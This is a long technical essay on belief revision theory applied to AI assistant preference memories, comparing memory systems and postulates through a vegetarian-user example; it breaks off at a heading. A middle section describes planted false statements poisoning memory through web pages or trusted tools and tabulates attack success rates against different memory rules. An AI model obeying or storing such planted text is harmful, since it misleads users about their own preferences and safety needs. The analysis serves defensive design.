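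Park doesn't say how many scenarios cover each postulate. Atlas, an open-source memory system, claims to satisfy the same seven postulates and also reports passing 49 of 49 scenarios. It lists 12 scenarios for success, nine each for consistency and core-retainment, eight for inclusion, seven for relevance, three for extensionality and one for vacuity.

Kumiho's tests also begin after a language model has turned the user's words into memory entries. One scenario uses two items named "color" and "colour". A memory system that stores them as separate items satisfies the formal postulates, even though it then records two favourite colours for the same user.

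### Benchmark scores and the missing ablation

Kumiho's best-known result is on LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of 401 questions in which a remark made weeks or months earlier should affect the answer but shares no wording with the question. In one case, a speaker named Joanna gives up sugar after feeling sluggish, and much later a speaker talks about indulging in new desserts. Kumiho scored 93.3%, against 45.7% for the best published alternative, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the whole conversation in its context window. The benchmark's creators reproduced the test with Park's setup and got results in the mid-80s, which is still a large lead.

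Kumiho's lead seems to come from search. When it saves a memory, a model describes, in different vocabulary, three to five imagined future scenes in which the memory would matter, and the system indexes those too. An earlier run that lacked this feature and two others scored 61.6% on 200 questions. All three features affect what the system finds or passes to the model, not how it revises beliefs. Park plans a fuller ablation, a test that removes components one at a time, but its four configurations vary the same features. So no experiment compares moving a tag with overwriting the entry or adding a new one.

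Park credits belief revision with one result on LoCoMo, an older benchmark, where Kumiho correctly declined to answer 97.5% of questions about things that never came up. Park attributes this to the architecture, since the graph contains nothing fabricated. An append-only memory of what users said contains nothing fabricated either, whereas Kumiho's graph contains the imagined scenes. If those count as stored beliefs, they also violate inclusion, because "the user will check menus before agreeing to dinner" doesn't follow from anything the user said.

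Comparisons between systems also need care because a model judged the LoCoMo-Plus answers. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) scored the same set of LoCoMo answers at 32.45 with a strict count of matching words and at 59.97 with a generous model judge.

Park acknowledges that LoCoMo doesn't test the revision rules, and says the field lacks a benchmark whose questions an agent can answer only if it has revised its beliefs correctly. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) uses a benchmark of roughly this kind, StateChangeBench, which tests both how a memory changes and what the agent does afterwards.

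### Three storage rules and the running dialogue

Most deployed systems make no claim about postulates, but their rules are simple enough to check by hand. Three types cover the products described so far. A memory can overwrite the value in a slot, close the old entry with an end date, or append the new entry and leave the old one alone. (Kumiho with one belief per item works like the first, except that it keeps the replaced value in the graph.)

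Assume that the model reads every message correctly, gives each fact its own entry and knows that a user has one diet at a time. S1 and S2 then produce the same three entries under every rule, and S3 adds a booking for Friday. The rules differ only at S4. This is what each memory holds a week later:

| Entry | Overwrite | Close with a date | Append only |
|---|---|---|---|
| vegetarian | gone | ended at S4 | current |
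| eats meat | current | current | current |
| allergic to nuts | current | current | current |
| likes spicy food | current | current | current |
| steakhouse on Friday | current | ended on Friday | current |

Suppose that the model misreads S3 and extracts "eats meat" from the steakhouse booking. The overwriting memory loses the diet entry and cannot recover it. The dated memory wrongly ends the diet on the day of the booking, but keeps the old record, so the entry can be restored. The append-only memory gains a false entry but keeps the diet entry unchanged. Appending therefore handles this error best and overwriting worst, which is the reverse of their ranking for consistency.

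The next table again assumes correct reading. "Stored" means the entries that the memory treats as current, and "answered" means what the assistant acts on when the user asks for a dinner suggestion after S4.

| Postulate | Overwrite | Close with a date | Append only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, stored | yes | yes | yes |
| Success, answered | if the search finds "eats meat" | if the search finds "eats meat" | only if the model also prefers it to "vegetarian" |
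| Inclusion, stored | yes | yes | yes |
| Inclusion, answered | if the model adds no guesses | if the model adds no guesses | if the model adds no guesses |
| Vacuity, stored | yes | yes | yes |
| Vacuity, answered | if new entries don't crowd out old ones | if new entries don't crowd out old ones | same, with more entries competing |
| Consistency, stored | yes | yes | no |
| Consistency, answered | yes | if the search skips ended entries | depends on the model each time |
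| Relevance, stored | yes | yes | yes, since nothing goes |
| Relevance, answered | if the search still finds the rest | if the search still finds the rest | if the search still finds the rest |
| Extensionality, stored | not for paraphrases | not for paraphrases | not for paraphrases |
| Extensionality, answered | not for paraphrases | not for paraphrases | not for paraphrases |

Strictly speaking, relevance is a condition on removal. Here it means that S4 does not cause the memory to lose any entry unrelated to diet. The table omits closure because closure applies only to answers, and under all three rules, whether the answers satisfy it depends on the model.

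Considering only what is stored, systems that overwrite or date stored preferences fail only extensionality, while append-only systems also fail consistency. Most of the "yes" entries become conditional when the assistant has to answer a question.

### From the stored entry to the answer

The favourite-colour example in Park's paper shows that Kumiho's search results can differ from its formal belief base. On 5 February Kumiho stored that a user's favourite colour was blue. Two days later the user said it was black, and Kumiho created a new version and moved the tag to it. By the formal definition, the belief base then contained only black. But a search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue first, with a score of 4.70 against 3.27. The assistant can still answer correctly because it has instructions to prefer the most recently created memory when two conflict. Kumiho's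 answer therefore depends on the same rule that simpler products use.

The paper gives two accounts of why the old version turned up. In the formal model, the search considers only tagged versions. In the implementation, the filter the paper describes checks whether the item is deprecated, and replacing a version doesn't deprecate its item. Park also writes that old versions with some other tag should stay searchable so that users can ask what they originally said. Park states that the proofs cover the belief base, not the part of it a search returns.

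An assistant's answers can violate Vacuity even when no stored entry has changed, because searches return a limited number of results. In its LoCoMo test, Kumiho recalled at most three memories per query. After Friday, the append-only memory in the example has five current entries about food, the overwriting memory has four and the dated memory has three. If a dinner search returned three of these entries at random, it would omit the nut allergy 40% of the time with the append-only memory, 25% with the overwriting memory and never with the dated memory. Real searches don't rank at random, and most return more than three results, but real memories also contain far more than five entries. Park notes that an irrelevant new memory with a high score can push a relevant one off the list. If "likes spicy food" displaces the nut allergy this way, checking the stored entries won't reveal the problem.

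Some newer designs don't divide entries strictly into believed and not believed. *PACMI* (2026) describes a memory that tracks which entries depend on which, much as Doyle's truth maintenance systems did, but gives each entry a degree of validity instead of marking it in or out. This degree raises or lowers the entry's rank in searches, so an outdated diet would rank lower without disappearing. No one can test such a memory against the postulates without first deciding how low an entry must rank before it no longer counts as a belief.

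An agent's beliefs may also lie outside the memory. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that they can be spread over stored entries, retrieved text, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, which makes AGM theory harder to apply. For instance, if the current conversation still contains "I'm vegetarian", correcting the stored entry may not change the next answer.

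For a preference memory, the assistant's answers matter most, because users see its suggestions but never the belief base. A developer should therefore test the postulates on the answers too, by asking for a dinner suggestion before and after each message. Tests on the stored entries still help show which step went wrong. When answers depend on a model choosing between conflicting entries, the model itself also needs testing. *AGM-Bench* turns six postulates, including Success, Vacuity and Extensionality, into tests of how language models revise their conclusions, and adds tests for Darwiche and Pearl's postulates.

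### Why rewording changes the result

Extensionality is the only postulate that fails in every column, and users will often encounter this failure. "I eat meat again" and "I've gone back to eating meat" mean the same thing, so by Gärdenfors's test, updating the memory with either one should leave it with the same implications.

In an overwriting memory, the result depends on which slot the model chooses. The model may store the first sentence as diet = "eats meat", which replaces "vegetarian". It may store the second as eating habits = "has resumed meat". If that slot doesn't exist yet, the system creates it and leaves diet = "vegetarian" in place. The memory then holds contradictory entries, even though its rule for slots worked as designed.

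A system that dates its memories also has to choose the dates. "I've gone back to eating meat" suggests an earlier change, so the model might date it from before the message, but date "I eat meat again" from the message itself. The system would then answer questions about last month differently depending on the wording. The model also has to detect the conflict with "vegetarian" before it can close that entry, and it may do so with only one of the two wordings.

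Appending avoids both decisions, so the two memories differ only in the text of one entry. That difference can change the answer because searches score entries by their wording. In a search for restaurants, one sentence may rank above "vegetarian" and the other below it. If the user says both sentences on different days, the memory may store both, leaving less room in the results for the allergy.

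Park's proof of extensionality doesn't cover paraphrases, because under independence two atoms are equivalent only if they are identical. The paper accepts that a model may turn the same belief into different atoms at different times, and calls this "a prompt engineering concern, not a formal one". That separation is reasonable in a proof, but few users repeat a preference word for word, so extensionality that doesn't cover paraphrases guarantees very little for a preference memory.

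A fixed vocabulary would reduce the problem. If the model has to choose the slot and the value from a list, both sentences should produce diet = "eats meat", and a tester can count how often they don't. But some preferences fit no slot. The system would have to store "I only like spicy food in vegetarian curries" as free text, and it would store paraphrases of that sentence as unpredictably as before.

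### Atlas and MnemeBrain

Atlas builds on Kumiho's theory. Its documentation describes its revisions as verified against Park's correspondence theorem, so the gaps in the proofs of vacuity, relevance and core-retainment weaken that claim too. Kumiho identifies which beliefs depend on a revised one, and Atlas then recalculates its confidence in each of them. In its demonstration, the price of a coffee product rises from $89 to $129, and confidence in a belief that relied on the old price falls from 0.88 to 0.77. An assistant could treat "needs a vegetarian meal on flights" the same way after S4, although a small drop in confidence is a weak response when the reason for the entry has gone. Atlas is still at the alpha stage, and its documentation recommends other systems for remembering conversations. On the project's own benchmark of 149 synthetic questions, Atlas scored 100% and Graphiti scored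 71%.

MnemeBrain handles conflict differently. It stores evidence for and against each belief, never deletes any, and gives the belief one of the logician Nuel Belnap's four values: true, false, both or neither. The documentation uses the example of a vegetarian who orders steak. "User is vegetarian" becomes "both" when there is substantial evidence on each side. In Belnap's logic a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement, so the memory can hold one safely. The documentation also cites AGM and says that the system withdraws as little evidence as it needs to restore consistency, which is hard to reconcile with treating "both" as a stable state.

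The weight of evidence halves every 90 days for preferences and every 365 days for facts. In the documentation's example, the user's statement that they are vegetarian has a weight of 0.8, and their steak order has a weight of 0.9. If both are recent, the formula gives a confidence of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%, that the user is vegetarian. If the user ordered the steak a year after the statement, the confidence is about 5%. So a system that counted S3 as evidence against the diet could nearly overturn it with one booking, just because the user hadn't mentioned being vegetarian for a while. A nut allergy stored as a fact would also drop to a quarter of its weight after two years, although an allergy doesn't become doubtful because nobody has mentioned it.

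On MnemeBrain's own benchmark, the full MnemeBrain system scored 100% and Mem0 scored 29%, while several others scored zero. The benchmark favours MnemeBrain's design because it checks whether a system represents contradictions explicitly, which most memory systems cannot do.

MnemeBrain also violates Success. If a user says "I eat meat again" a week after S1, the system weighs the new statement against the old one and may list the diet as disputed, even though the user has just stated their current diet.

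## Whether the newest statement should always be accepted

MnemeBrain is unusual in weighing a user's latest statement against older ones. Under both the Success postulate and the engineers' rule "prefer the most recent statement", a memory system accepts the latest statement. This is reasonable for preferences because users know what they like better than an assistant can, and some things, such as their diet, are theirs to decide. If a user says "I eat meat again", last year's dinners can't show that the statement is wrong. An assistant that kept suggesting vegetarian meals until the user had repeated the statement three times would be making a mistake and annoying the user.

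Logicians question Success, the postulate that new information must always be accepted, for a different reason. Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026), in *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, point out that belief revision assumes each new piece of information to be more reliable than what the agent already believes. When that assumption fails, a single false input gives the agent a false belief, even after hundreds of correct inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates.

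Users' authority doesn't justify always accepting the newest statement, because it covers only what they sincerely say about themselves. A memory stores whatever a model extracts from a conversation, which includes much more than sincere statements of that kind.

### Where accepting everything goes wrong

The steakhouse request is sincere, so there is no reason to distrust it. But if the model extracts "user eats meat" from it, Success requires the memory to store a belief the user never expressed.

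Jokes and role-play are harder to interpret. A vegetarian may write "I'd sell my grandmother for a bacon sandwich", or play a Viking in a story and order roast boar. Neither first-person statement describes the user's actual diet. Extraction errors can also put false entries in memory. If the model turns "My sister's the vegetarian, not me" into "user is vegetarian", the entry looks exactly like a correct one.

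Some of the text in a conversation comes from people other than the user. A user may paste in an email from a friend who writes "I can't stand spicy food", or ask for a summary of a restaurant's page that addresses "steak lovers like you". Someone may also plant such a sentence.

New statements can also come from the assistant itself. For example, it might say, "As a steak lover, you'll enjoy Bruno's", and the user might not object. Mem0's current version gives the assistant's statements the same weight as the user's, so the assistant can later treat its own guess as evidence. An assistant's remarks are good evidence of what it did, such as which table it booked, but not of what the user likes.

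A user's sincere statement can still be unsafe to accept when it concerns a fact they don't control, such as an allergy. For example, a user who has an allergy may type "no allergies" while rushing through a group booking because they are thinking only of their guests.

### Three replacements for Success

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) defines non-prioritised revision as revision that gives new information no special priority for being new. Three non-prioritised methods are relevant here. In the table, * is ordinary AGM revision.

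| Method | Rule | What replaces Success |
|---|---|---|
| Screened revision (Makinson) | Revise by p if p is consistent with the core beliefs; otherwise change nothing. | The agent accepts p unless it contradicts the core. |
| Credibility-limited revision (Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa) | If p is in the set C of credible statements, the result is K * p; otherwise it is K. | The agent either accepts p or changes nothing. |
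| Selective revision (Fermé and Hansson) | The result is K * f(p), where f(p) is normally a consequence of p. | The agent accepts f(p), which may be only part of p. |

With screened revision, a developer could make the nut allergy a core belief. The assistant would then accept "I eat meat again" and reject "I can eat anything", and it couldn't drop the allergy in order to accept some other statement. The drawback is that a user who has outgrown the allergy can't remove it by telling the assistant, so the developer has to provide another way, such as a settings page.

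*Credibility limited revision*, by Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, studies five ways to construct the second method. The assignments in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) give one way to picture it. The agent ranks only the situations it is willing to consider, which include all those it currently thinks possible. A statement is credible if it is true in at least one of the ranked situations. If an assistant considers only situations in which the user is allergic, it behaves as it would under screened revision with the allergy as the core.

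Judgments about which statements are credible must follow some logical rules. If the assistant would accept "allergic to cashews", it must also accept the more general "allergic to some kind of nut". *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* adds that "p or q" is credible only if at least one of p and q is credible. An assistant that would accept neither "the user is vegan" nor "the user eats only fish" therefore shouldn't accept "the user is vegan or eats only fish".

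Both methods accept or reject a statement as a whole. If a user says "I eat meat again and my nut allergy is gone", an assistant that protects the allergy rejects the whole sentence and keeps the old diet in memory. Under selective revision, the function f can keep "eats meat again" and leave out the rest. The theory doesn't specify f, so the developer has to decide which parts of a statement to keep.

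*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) describes a middle course for statements that are only fairly credible, in which the agent gives up the statement's negation but doesn't add the statement itself. If a friend's email mentions that the user "eats everything these days", the assistant would stop believing that the user is vegetarian without concluding that they eat meat. This is sensible for a diet but dangerous for an allergy, because an assistant that no longer believes the user is allergic to nuts may recommend them.

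All of these rules judge a statement by its content, but most of the problem cases depend on who said it. "The user has no nut allergy" may be worth believing from the user's doctor but not from a caterer's website. A developer can make C depend on the source, but these theories take only a sentence as input. In *Ranking Theory*, Huber contrasts such "naked" sentences with inputs that also specify how firmly the agent should hold the new belief.

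### Counting evidence for and against

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions assign each situation a number that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves it, and at least one situation gets 0. A statement's rank of disbelief is the lowest number among the situations in which it is true. In *Ranking Theory*, Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn combine belief and disbelief into a two-sided rank, τ(p) = κ(¬p) − κ(p), where κ is the rank of disbelief. The agent believes p if τ(p) is positive, disbelieves it if τ(p) is negative, and has no view if τ(p) is zero.

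Suppose "vegetarian" stands at +3 and "allergic to nuts" at +5, and an unexplained steakhouse booking counts as one point against "vegetarian". To account for a booking, the assistant adds 1 to the number for every situation in which the user is vegetarian, then lowers all the numbers equally so that the lowest is 0 again.

| Situation | At first | After one booking | After four bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
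| vegetarian, allergic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| eats meat, allergic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| vegetarian, not allergic | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| eats meat, not allergic | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Rank of "vegetarian"** | **+3** | **+2** | **−1** |

After one booking, the belief is at +2, so the assistant keeps it. After three, the assistant has no view, and after the fourth it believes that the user eats meat. The allergy stays at +5 throughout. A direct statement can count for more than a booking. If "I eat meat again" counts for ten points, it moves the diet belief from +3 to −7 at once, which gives the user the authority that Success was meant to protect.

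According to *Belief Revision II* (2013), the input in Spohn's own rule sets the new rank, while a later rule by Prakash Shenoy treats the input as a change from the old rank. Under Spohn's rule, a booking read as "eats meat, with firmness 1" would move the diet from +3 straight to −1, however often the user had said they were vegetarian, and further bookings read the same way would have no effect. Under Shenoy's rule, each booking would shift the rank again, so evidence would accumulate.

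Developers can also require a belief to exceed some threshold above zero before the assistant acts on it. Kern-Isberner and colleagues show that the resulting beliefs are consistent and logically closed at any threshold. A probability threshold doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an assistant believes whatever is at least 90% likely, and "vegetarian" and "allergic" are independent and each 92% likely. The assistant then believes both statements but not their conjunction, which is about 85% likely.

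The weak point of using numbers for strength of belief is choosing them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2008) object in *Improvement Operators* that an application that receives only a sentence has no principled way to decide how strongly to believe it.

### When weak evidence adds up

Konieczny and Pino Pérez's improvement operators use only a plausibility order, without numbers. They replace Success with the requirement that the agent come to believe any statement after some finite number of repetitions. Each repetition raises the situations where the statement is true by one level of plausibility relative to the others. C1, C2 and independence carry over in adapted form.

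An order can't record how far apart two situations are, though. If "vegetarian" and "eats meat" are the only possibilities, one booking makes them tie and a second overturns the belief that the user is vegetarian. If the assistant also tracks spice, with both vegetarian situations ranked above both meat ones and no ties, overturning that belief takes three bookings. The strength of the belief about diet then depends on what else the assistant tracks, which is a good reason to use numbers despite their drawbacks.

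*Credibility-Limited Improvement Operators*, by Booth, Fermé and colleagues, describes an agent that immediately accepts any statement in a set it considers credible. A statement outside that set isn't accepted immediately but still becomes more plausible. If an assistant didn't consider a friend's email about the user's diet credible, the email would leave the stored diet unchanged but make a second hint count for more.

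Even slow accumulation is a risk for an allergy, since fifty careless remarks shouldn't together convince the assistant that cashews are safe. *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (2016) also rejects Success where evidence is additive, but allows infinite gaps in plausibility that no number of ordinary inputs can close. If such a gap protected the record of an allergy, only a stronger kind of evidence, such as an explicit confirmation, would overturn it.

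Schwind and colleagues prove that accumulating evidence in this way leads to the truth if the inputs are independent and each is more likely, by at least some fixed margin, to fit the true situation than any given false one. In simulations with six yes/no questions, the agent settled on the truth in fewer than 50 inputs when the margin was 20 percentage points, and never needed more than 200 when the margin was above 10 points.

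Preference memories often fail to meet these conditions. Ten steakhouse bookings made because the user's boss likes steak are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and a vegetarian with that boss could have made all of them. The theorem also assumes that the truth doesn't change. If a user has mentioned being vegetarian fifty times, and each mention added one point, a ten-point statement that they now eat meat won't be enough to change the stored preference. A developer should therefore cap the points a diet can accumulate, or let a direct statement from the user override the total.

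### When weighting by reliability helps

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* tests a related method in a working memory called Nous. Nous stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as diet, and updates these probabilities using Bayes' theorem. For an input "eats meat" with reliability r, Nous assigns probability r to receiving that input if the user does eat meat, and divides the remaining 1 − r among the other values.

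On 385 questions from three conversations in the LoCoMo benchmark, the Bayesian method did not improve accuracy. A model judge marked 69.6% of its answers correct, compared with 72.5% when the newest value simply replaced the old one. According to the paper, this is because LoCoMo rarely contains contradictory evidence of uneven quality, and because the extraction step had given every input the same reliability, which left the method no differences in reliability to use.

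In the next experiment, a model therefore estimated reliability from the wording. It gave confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones, with phrases like "I think" or "if I recall", an average of 0.23. The test used 60 scripted scenarios in which a fact might change and some statements were false. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the current value.

| Scenario | Newest wins | Most frequent wins | Model reads every statement | Weighted by reliability |
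|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable fact, noisy statements | 42 | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| reliable and unreliable statements conflict | 25 | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| the fact changes cleanly | 100 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| the fact has changed only recently | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| false statements sound confident | 42 | 50 | 17 | 0 |

"Newest wins" was right every time when the fact had really changed, so weighting could not improve on it for statements like S4. Weighting helped only with noisy statements, and that benefit depended on confident statements being true. The experimenters had made them true in four of the five kinds of scenario. In the fifth, they made the confident statements false, and weighting was wrong every time.

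How confident a statement sounds is a poor guide to whether it should replace a stored preference. A user recorded as vegetarian might say "Book a steakhouse for Friday" or order boar while role-playing a Viking. Neither request contains a hedge, but neither necessarily means that the user's diet has changed. If the same user says "I think I might eat meat again", the hedge means that the user is still undecided, not that they have a settled preference and are unsure what it is.

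### Capping trust by source

Anyone can make a statement sound confident. When the experimenters planted false statements worded as confirmed facts, the model rated their reliability at 0.96. The experimenters' remedy is to assign each source a trust level and cap the reliability suggested by the wording at that level, so a statement from a web page with a trust level of 0.2 can't score above 0.2, however it is worded.

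They simulated an attacker who plants false entries through such a source against a belief that rests on four trusted statements. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, over 400 trials for each combination:

| Memory rule | 1 planted entry | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep everything, majority wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trust based on wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
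| Trust capped by source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A memory that applies Success regardless of source is in the first row, where one planted sentence is enough. The cap blocked any number of planted entries when the source's trust was at most 0.5, but failed when it was above about 0.55.

That limit follows from the formula when an attribute has two possible values. An input with reliability 0.5 is then equally likely whichever value is true, so it changes nothing, while the effects of inputs with higher reliability add up. With more values, the safe level should be lower. Suppose there are ten possible diets, all equally likely at first, and four trusted statements, each with reliability 0.9. By the same formula, 22 planted entries with reliability 0.2 would be enough to overturn those statements. A developer would need to set the ceiling according to the number of values, or give untrusted sources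 no weight.

The cap also blocks true corrections. When a reliable source arrived through a channel with a cap of 0.3, accuracy on the conflict scenarios fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest. In a preference memory, this could happen with an uploaded letter from an allergy clinic. It makes sense for an assistant to add a nut allergy on weak evidence, because avoiding nuts needlessly does little harm, but to require much better evidence before removing it.

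A planted statement can also reach the memory through a trusted tool. In the paper's experiments, every attack succeeded when the statement took on the tool's trust level. Attacks failed again only when the statement kept the low trust of its original source, which requires tracking that isn't implemented in the paper. The experiments were synthetic, and the experimenters assigned the trust levels themselves. But preference memories have such a tool built in, because they summarise their own entries. If "steak lovers like you" from a web page is summarised as "user loves steak", the summary should carry no more trust than the page. The assistant's guesses should also keep their original trust level, or the assistant could become more confident in them just by repeating them.

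### Accepting the steakhouse for Friday only

S3 needs none of these methods if the memory records what the user meant. "A steakhouse is fine on Friday" contradicts nothing in memory, so the assistant can accept it in full, satisfying the success postulate, and keep the diet. Selective revision can produce the same result by extracting "steakhouses are fine" and then weakening it to Friday, but that misdescribes what happened. The user never made the general claim, and the assistant has no reason to reject any part of the request.

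A preference can be limited to a context or a person as well as a period of time. The Viking's taste for boar applies to the story, the sister's diet to the sister, and the window seat to this flight. The Cookbook keeps session notes separate from lasting notes, which is a simple version of this idea. When a sincere statement applies more narrowly than it sounds, scope is the better explanation, and distrusting the statement would be counterproductive.

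Limiting a statement's scope doesn't help with planted text, extraction errors or the assistant's own guesses. The assistant could accurately record that "a web page calls the user a steak lover", but it would still have to avoid inferring that the user likes steak. "No allergies" typed in haste also needs to be rejected or checked, because the user did mean it to apply to themselves. Scope helps only partly with jokes. If a user jokes that they would sell their grandmother for bacon, the offer isn't true in any scope, though the assistant might reasonably keep "likes bacon".

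The assistant can also set the scope too narrowly. If it treats every steak dinner as an exception that expires overnight, it learns nothing from forty of them. It should therefore keep expired exceptions as weak evidence, as in the table of bookings, and give little or no weight to those the user has explained. It can learn almost nothing about the user's diet from a dinner the boss chose, but somewhat more from a steak ordered for one at home.

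When that evidence brings a belief close to zero, the assistant can ask, "You've ordered steak a few times lately. Are you still vegetarian?" The user can answer in a word, and the assistant should accept that answer outright. Asking is worthwhile when the assistant can't tell an exception from a lasting change, or when a new entry would remove a safety restriction. Asking about every exception would be tiresome, and claims about the user's tastes from a web page aren't worth asking about. A system that writes its memories in the background can't ask at that moment, but it can hold the new entry until the next conversation and keep excluding nuts in the meantime.

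## What should happen when a user takes a statement back

An assistant that accepts what users say about their own tastes should also let them take it back. But "Forget what I said about spicy food, I never liked it" runs together three requests. The user may want the assistant to stop believing that they like spicy food, to believe that they don't, or to erase the record of what they said. Other users make only one of these requests:

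| Request | What the user might say | What the memory should hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop believing it | "Ignore what I said about spicy food, I'm not sure any more." | No view about spice. A history may still show the old statement, marked as withdrawn. |
| Believe the opposite | "I don't like spicy food." | The user doesn't like spicy food. |
| Erase the record | "Delete what I told you about spicy food." | No trace of the old statement. |

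In AGM theory, giving up a belief is called contraction, and adopting the opposite belief is called revision by the negation. The theory has no operation for erasing a record, because a belief set doesn't include where its beliefs came from.

Some memory systems can't distinguish withdrawing a statement from asserting its opposite. A model limited to ADD, UPDATE and NOOP may write "doesn't like spicy food" for a user who only said they weren't sure.

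### Whether restating a belief brings others back

One postulate for contraction, Recovery, concerns a belief that an agent gives up and later regains. It requires the agent to end up with everything it believed at the start:

K ⊆ (K ÷ A) + A

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Recovery one of the most debated topics in the field. An example adapted from a counterexample by Hansson shows the problem with it. Suppose an assistant believes that the user likes vindaloo, which implies that they like spicy food. The user says, "Ignore the idea that I like spicy food." The assistant must also drop the belief about vindaloo, because it implies the one just withdrawn. Months later the user discovers Sichuan hotpot and says, "I do like spicy food." Under Recovery, the assistant must now conclude that the user likes vindaloo, even though they haven't mentioned it again.

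This happens because contraction reopens only some of the situations the assistant had ruled out. The user could like both spicy food and vindaloo, like spicy food but not vindaloo, or like neither. At first only "both" is open. To stop believing that the user likes spicy food, the assistant reopens "neither". It doesn't reopen "spicy food but not vindaloo", because the user likes spicy food in that situation too. When the user says again that they like spicy food, the assistant rules out "neither", which leaves only "both". The assistant had kept the belief "if the user likes spicy food, they like vindaloo", which nobody had told it and which was in the belief set only because it follows from "likes vindaloo".

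A belief base doesn't have this problem. If the stored list contains "likes vindaloo" and "vindaloo is spicy", the assistant can delete the first entry and keep the second. The strange conditional was never on the list, so it disappears with the first entry. Restating "likes spicy food" then adds only that entry. This is why Recovery holds in the AGM model but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, not in closely related models that use belief bases.

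Kumiho's designer rejected Recovery, the principle that removing a belief and then adding it back restores the original beliefs, because it doesn't fit how the system works. When a user restates a belief that Kumiho has removed, the system creates a new version with the new content and leaves the old versions untagged.

Recovery stops an agent from giving up everything it knows to give up one belief, which the other basic postulates for contraction would allow. Relevance and core-retainment also prevent this for a stored list, so a preference memory can do without Recovery.

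The vindaloo should come back in one case, when the user cancels the withdrawal by saying something like "No, wait, I was right the first time". The assistant should then restore what it had before. It can do this by undoing its last change, without needing any postulate about restated beliefs.

### Undoing a change

Memory Bank has an undo of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, the service saves an uneditable version whenever it creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a developer can roll the entry back to any saved version. When the service changes or deletes entries automatically, its response identifies the previous version of each, so the developer can reverse that change. Versions last 365 days unless the developer sets another period. After an entry is deleted, its versions remain accessible for at most 48 hours, and the developer can still restore it during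 that time.

Rollback restores an earlier version of a record, regardless of what the record implies. A program has to request it, so the user's remark about hotpot wouldn't trigger it. Rollback can also restore too much. Suppose an entry read "vegetarian, likes vindaloo" in March and reads "eats meat" in June, after the user changed their diet and took back what they had said about liking spice. Rolling the entry back to restore the vindaloo would also list the user as vegetarian again. Each entry has its own versions, so if one message led the service to change three entries, the developer has to roll back all three to undo the message's effects fully.

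### An entry with two supports

Withdrawing a statement also raises the question of what to do with entries derived from it. Suppose a memory contains these four:

- (a) The user likes spicy food.
- (b) The user asked for extra chillies with a takeaway.
- (c) The user can handle a hot curry.
- (d) Order the hot version of curries.

The system derived (c) from (a), and later found that (b) also supports (c). It then derived (d) from (c). If the user now withdraws (a), should the system remove (c) and (d)?

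Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system was built for such questions. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, sketches how it works. The program attaches to each belief a list of justifications, and each justification names the beliefs it relies on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. In the example, the program proceeds like this:

1. At the start (a) and (b) are in. The program chooses one of the two justifications for (c), say the one from (a), as its current support. Since (c) is in, so is (d).
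2. The user withdraws (a), and the program marks it out. The justification from (a) to (c) is no longer valid.
3. The program looks for another valid justification for (c) and finds the one from (b). It makes that the current support, so (c) and (d) stay in.
4. The user explains that the chillies were for a flatmate. The system withdraws (b) as evidence about the user, (c) has no valid justification left, and both (c) and (d) go out.
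5. If the user later says that they like spicy food after all, (a) comes back in. So do (c) and (d), and the system doesn't have to derive them again.

The last step keeps the sensible part of Recovery, because the program restores a conclusion when the reasons for it are restored. It would not restore "likes vindaloo", because it has no justification leading from spicy food in general to vindaloo.

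A justification can also name beliefs that must be out. The step from (a) to (c) might hold only if the memory doesn't list a stomach ulcer. The program also doesn't allow circular support, which matters for an assistant that learns from its own actions. Otherwise, if the assistant orders hot curries because of (c) and then counts those orders as evidence for (c), the orders and (c) could keep each other in memory after (a) and (b) are gone.

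De Kleer's assumption-based system instead gives each belief a label, which lists the smallest sets of starting assumptions from which the belief follows. Suppose (a) and (b) are assumptions, and the labels of (c) and (d) each list the sets {a} and {b}. When the user withdraws (a), the program checks whether the remaining assumptions include every member of at least one set in a belief's label, without having to mark anything in or out. Because (b) remains, (c) and (d) still hold. If (c) had needed both (a) and (b), its label would have listed only the set {a, b}, and (c) would no longer hold.

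Labels also let a memory contain contradictions safely. De Kleer calls a set of assumptions that can't all be true a "nogood". If {vegetarian, eats meat} is a nogood, the program removes any set containing both from every label, and conclusions that rely on only one of the two remain available. Doyle's program maintains a single consistent state, which is enough for most assistants because they need only the current state. Labels take extra work to maintain, but they would let an assistant tell a user in advance which other entries would be removed if the user took a statement back.

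Zep's simpler rule, which removes only the data derived solely from a deleted message, would keep (c) after the message behind (a) is deleted, as Doyle's program does. But read literally, the rule would also keep an entry that can't be derived without the deleted message, as long as another message contributed to it. Suppose the user says, "My sister runs Bruno's", and later, "I'm eating at my sister's restaurant on Sunday". The system stores "eating at Bruno's on Sunday", which needs both messages. If the first message were deleted, Zep's rule would keep this entry because it wasn't derived only from that message, while either truth maintenance system would drop it.

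### Memories that outlast their reasons

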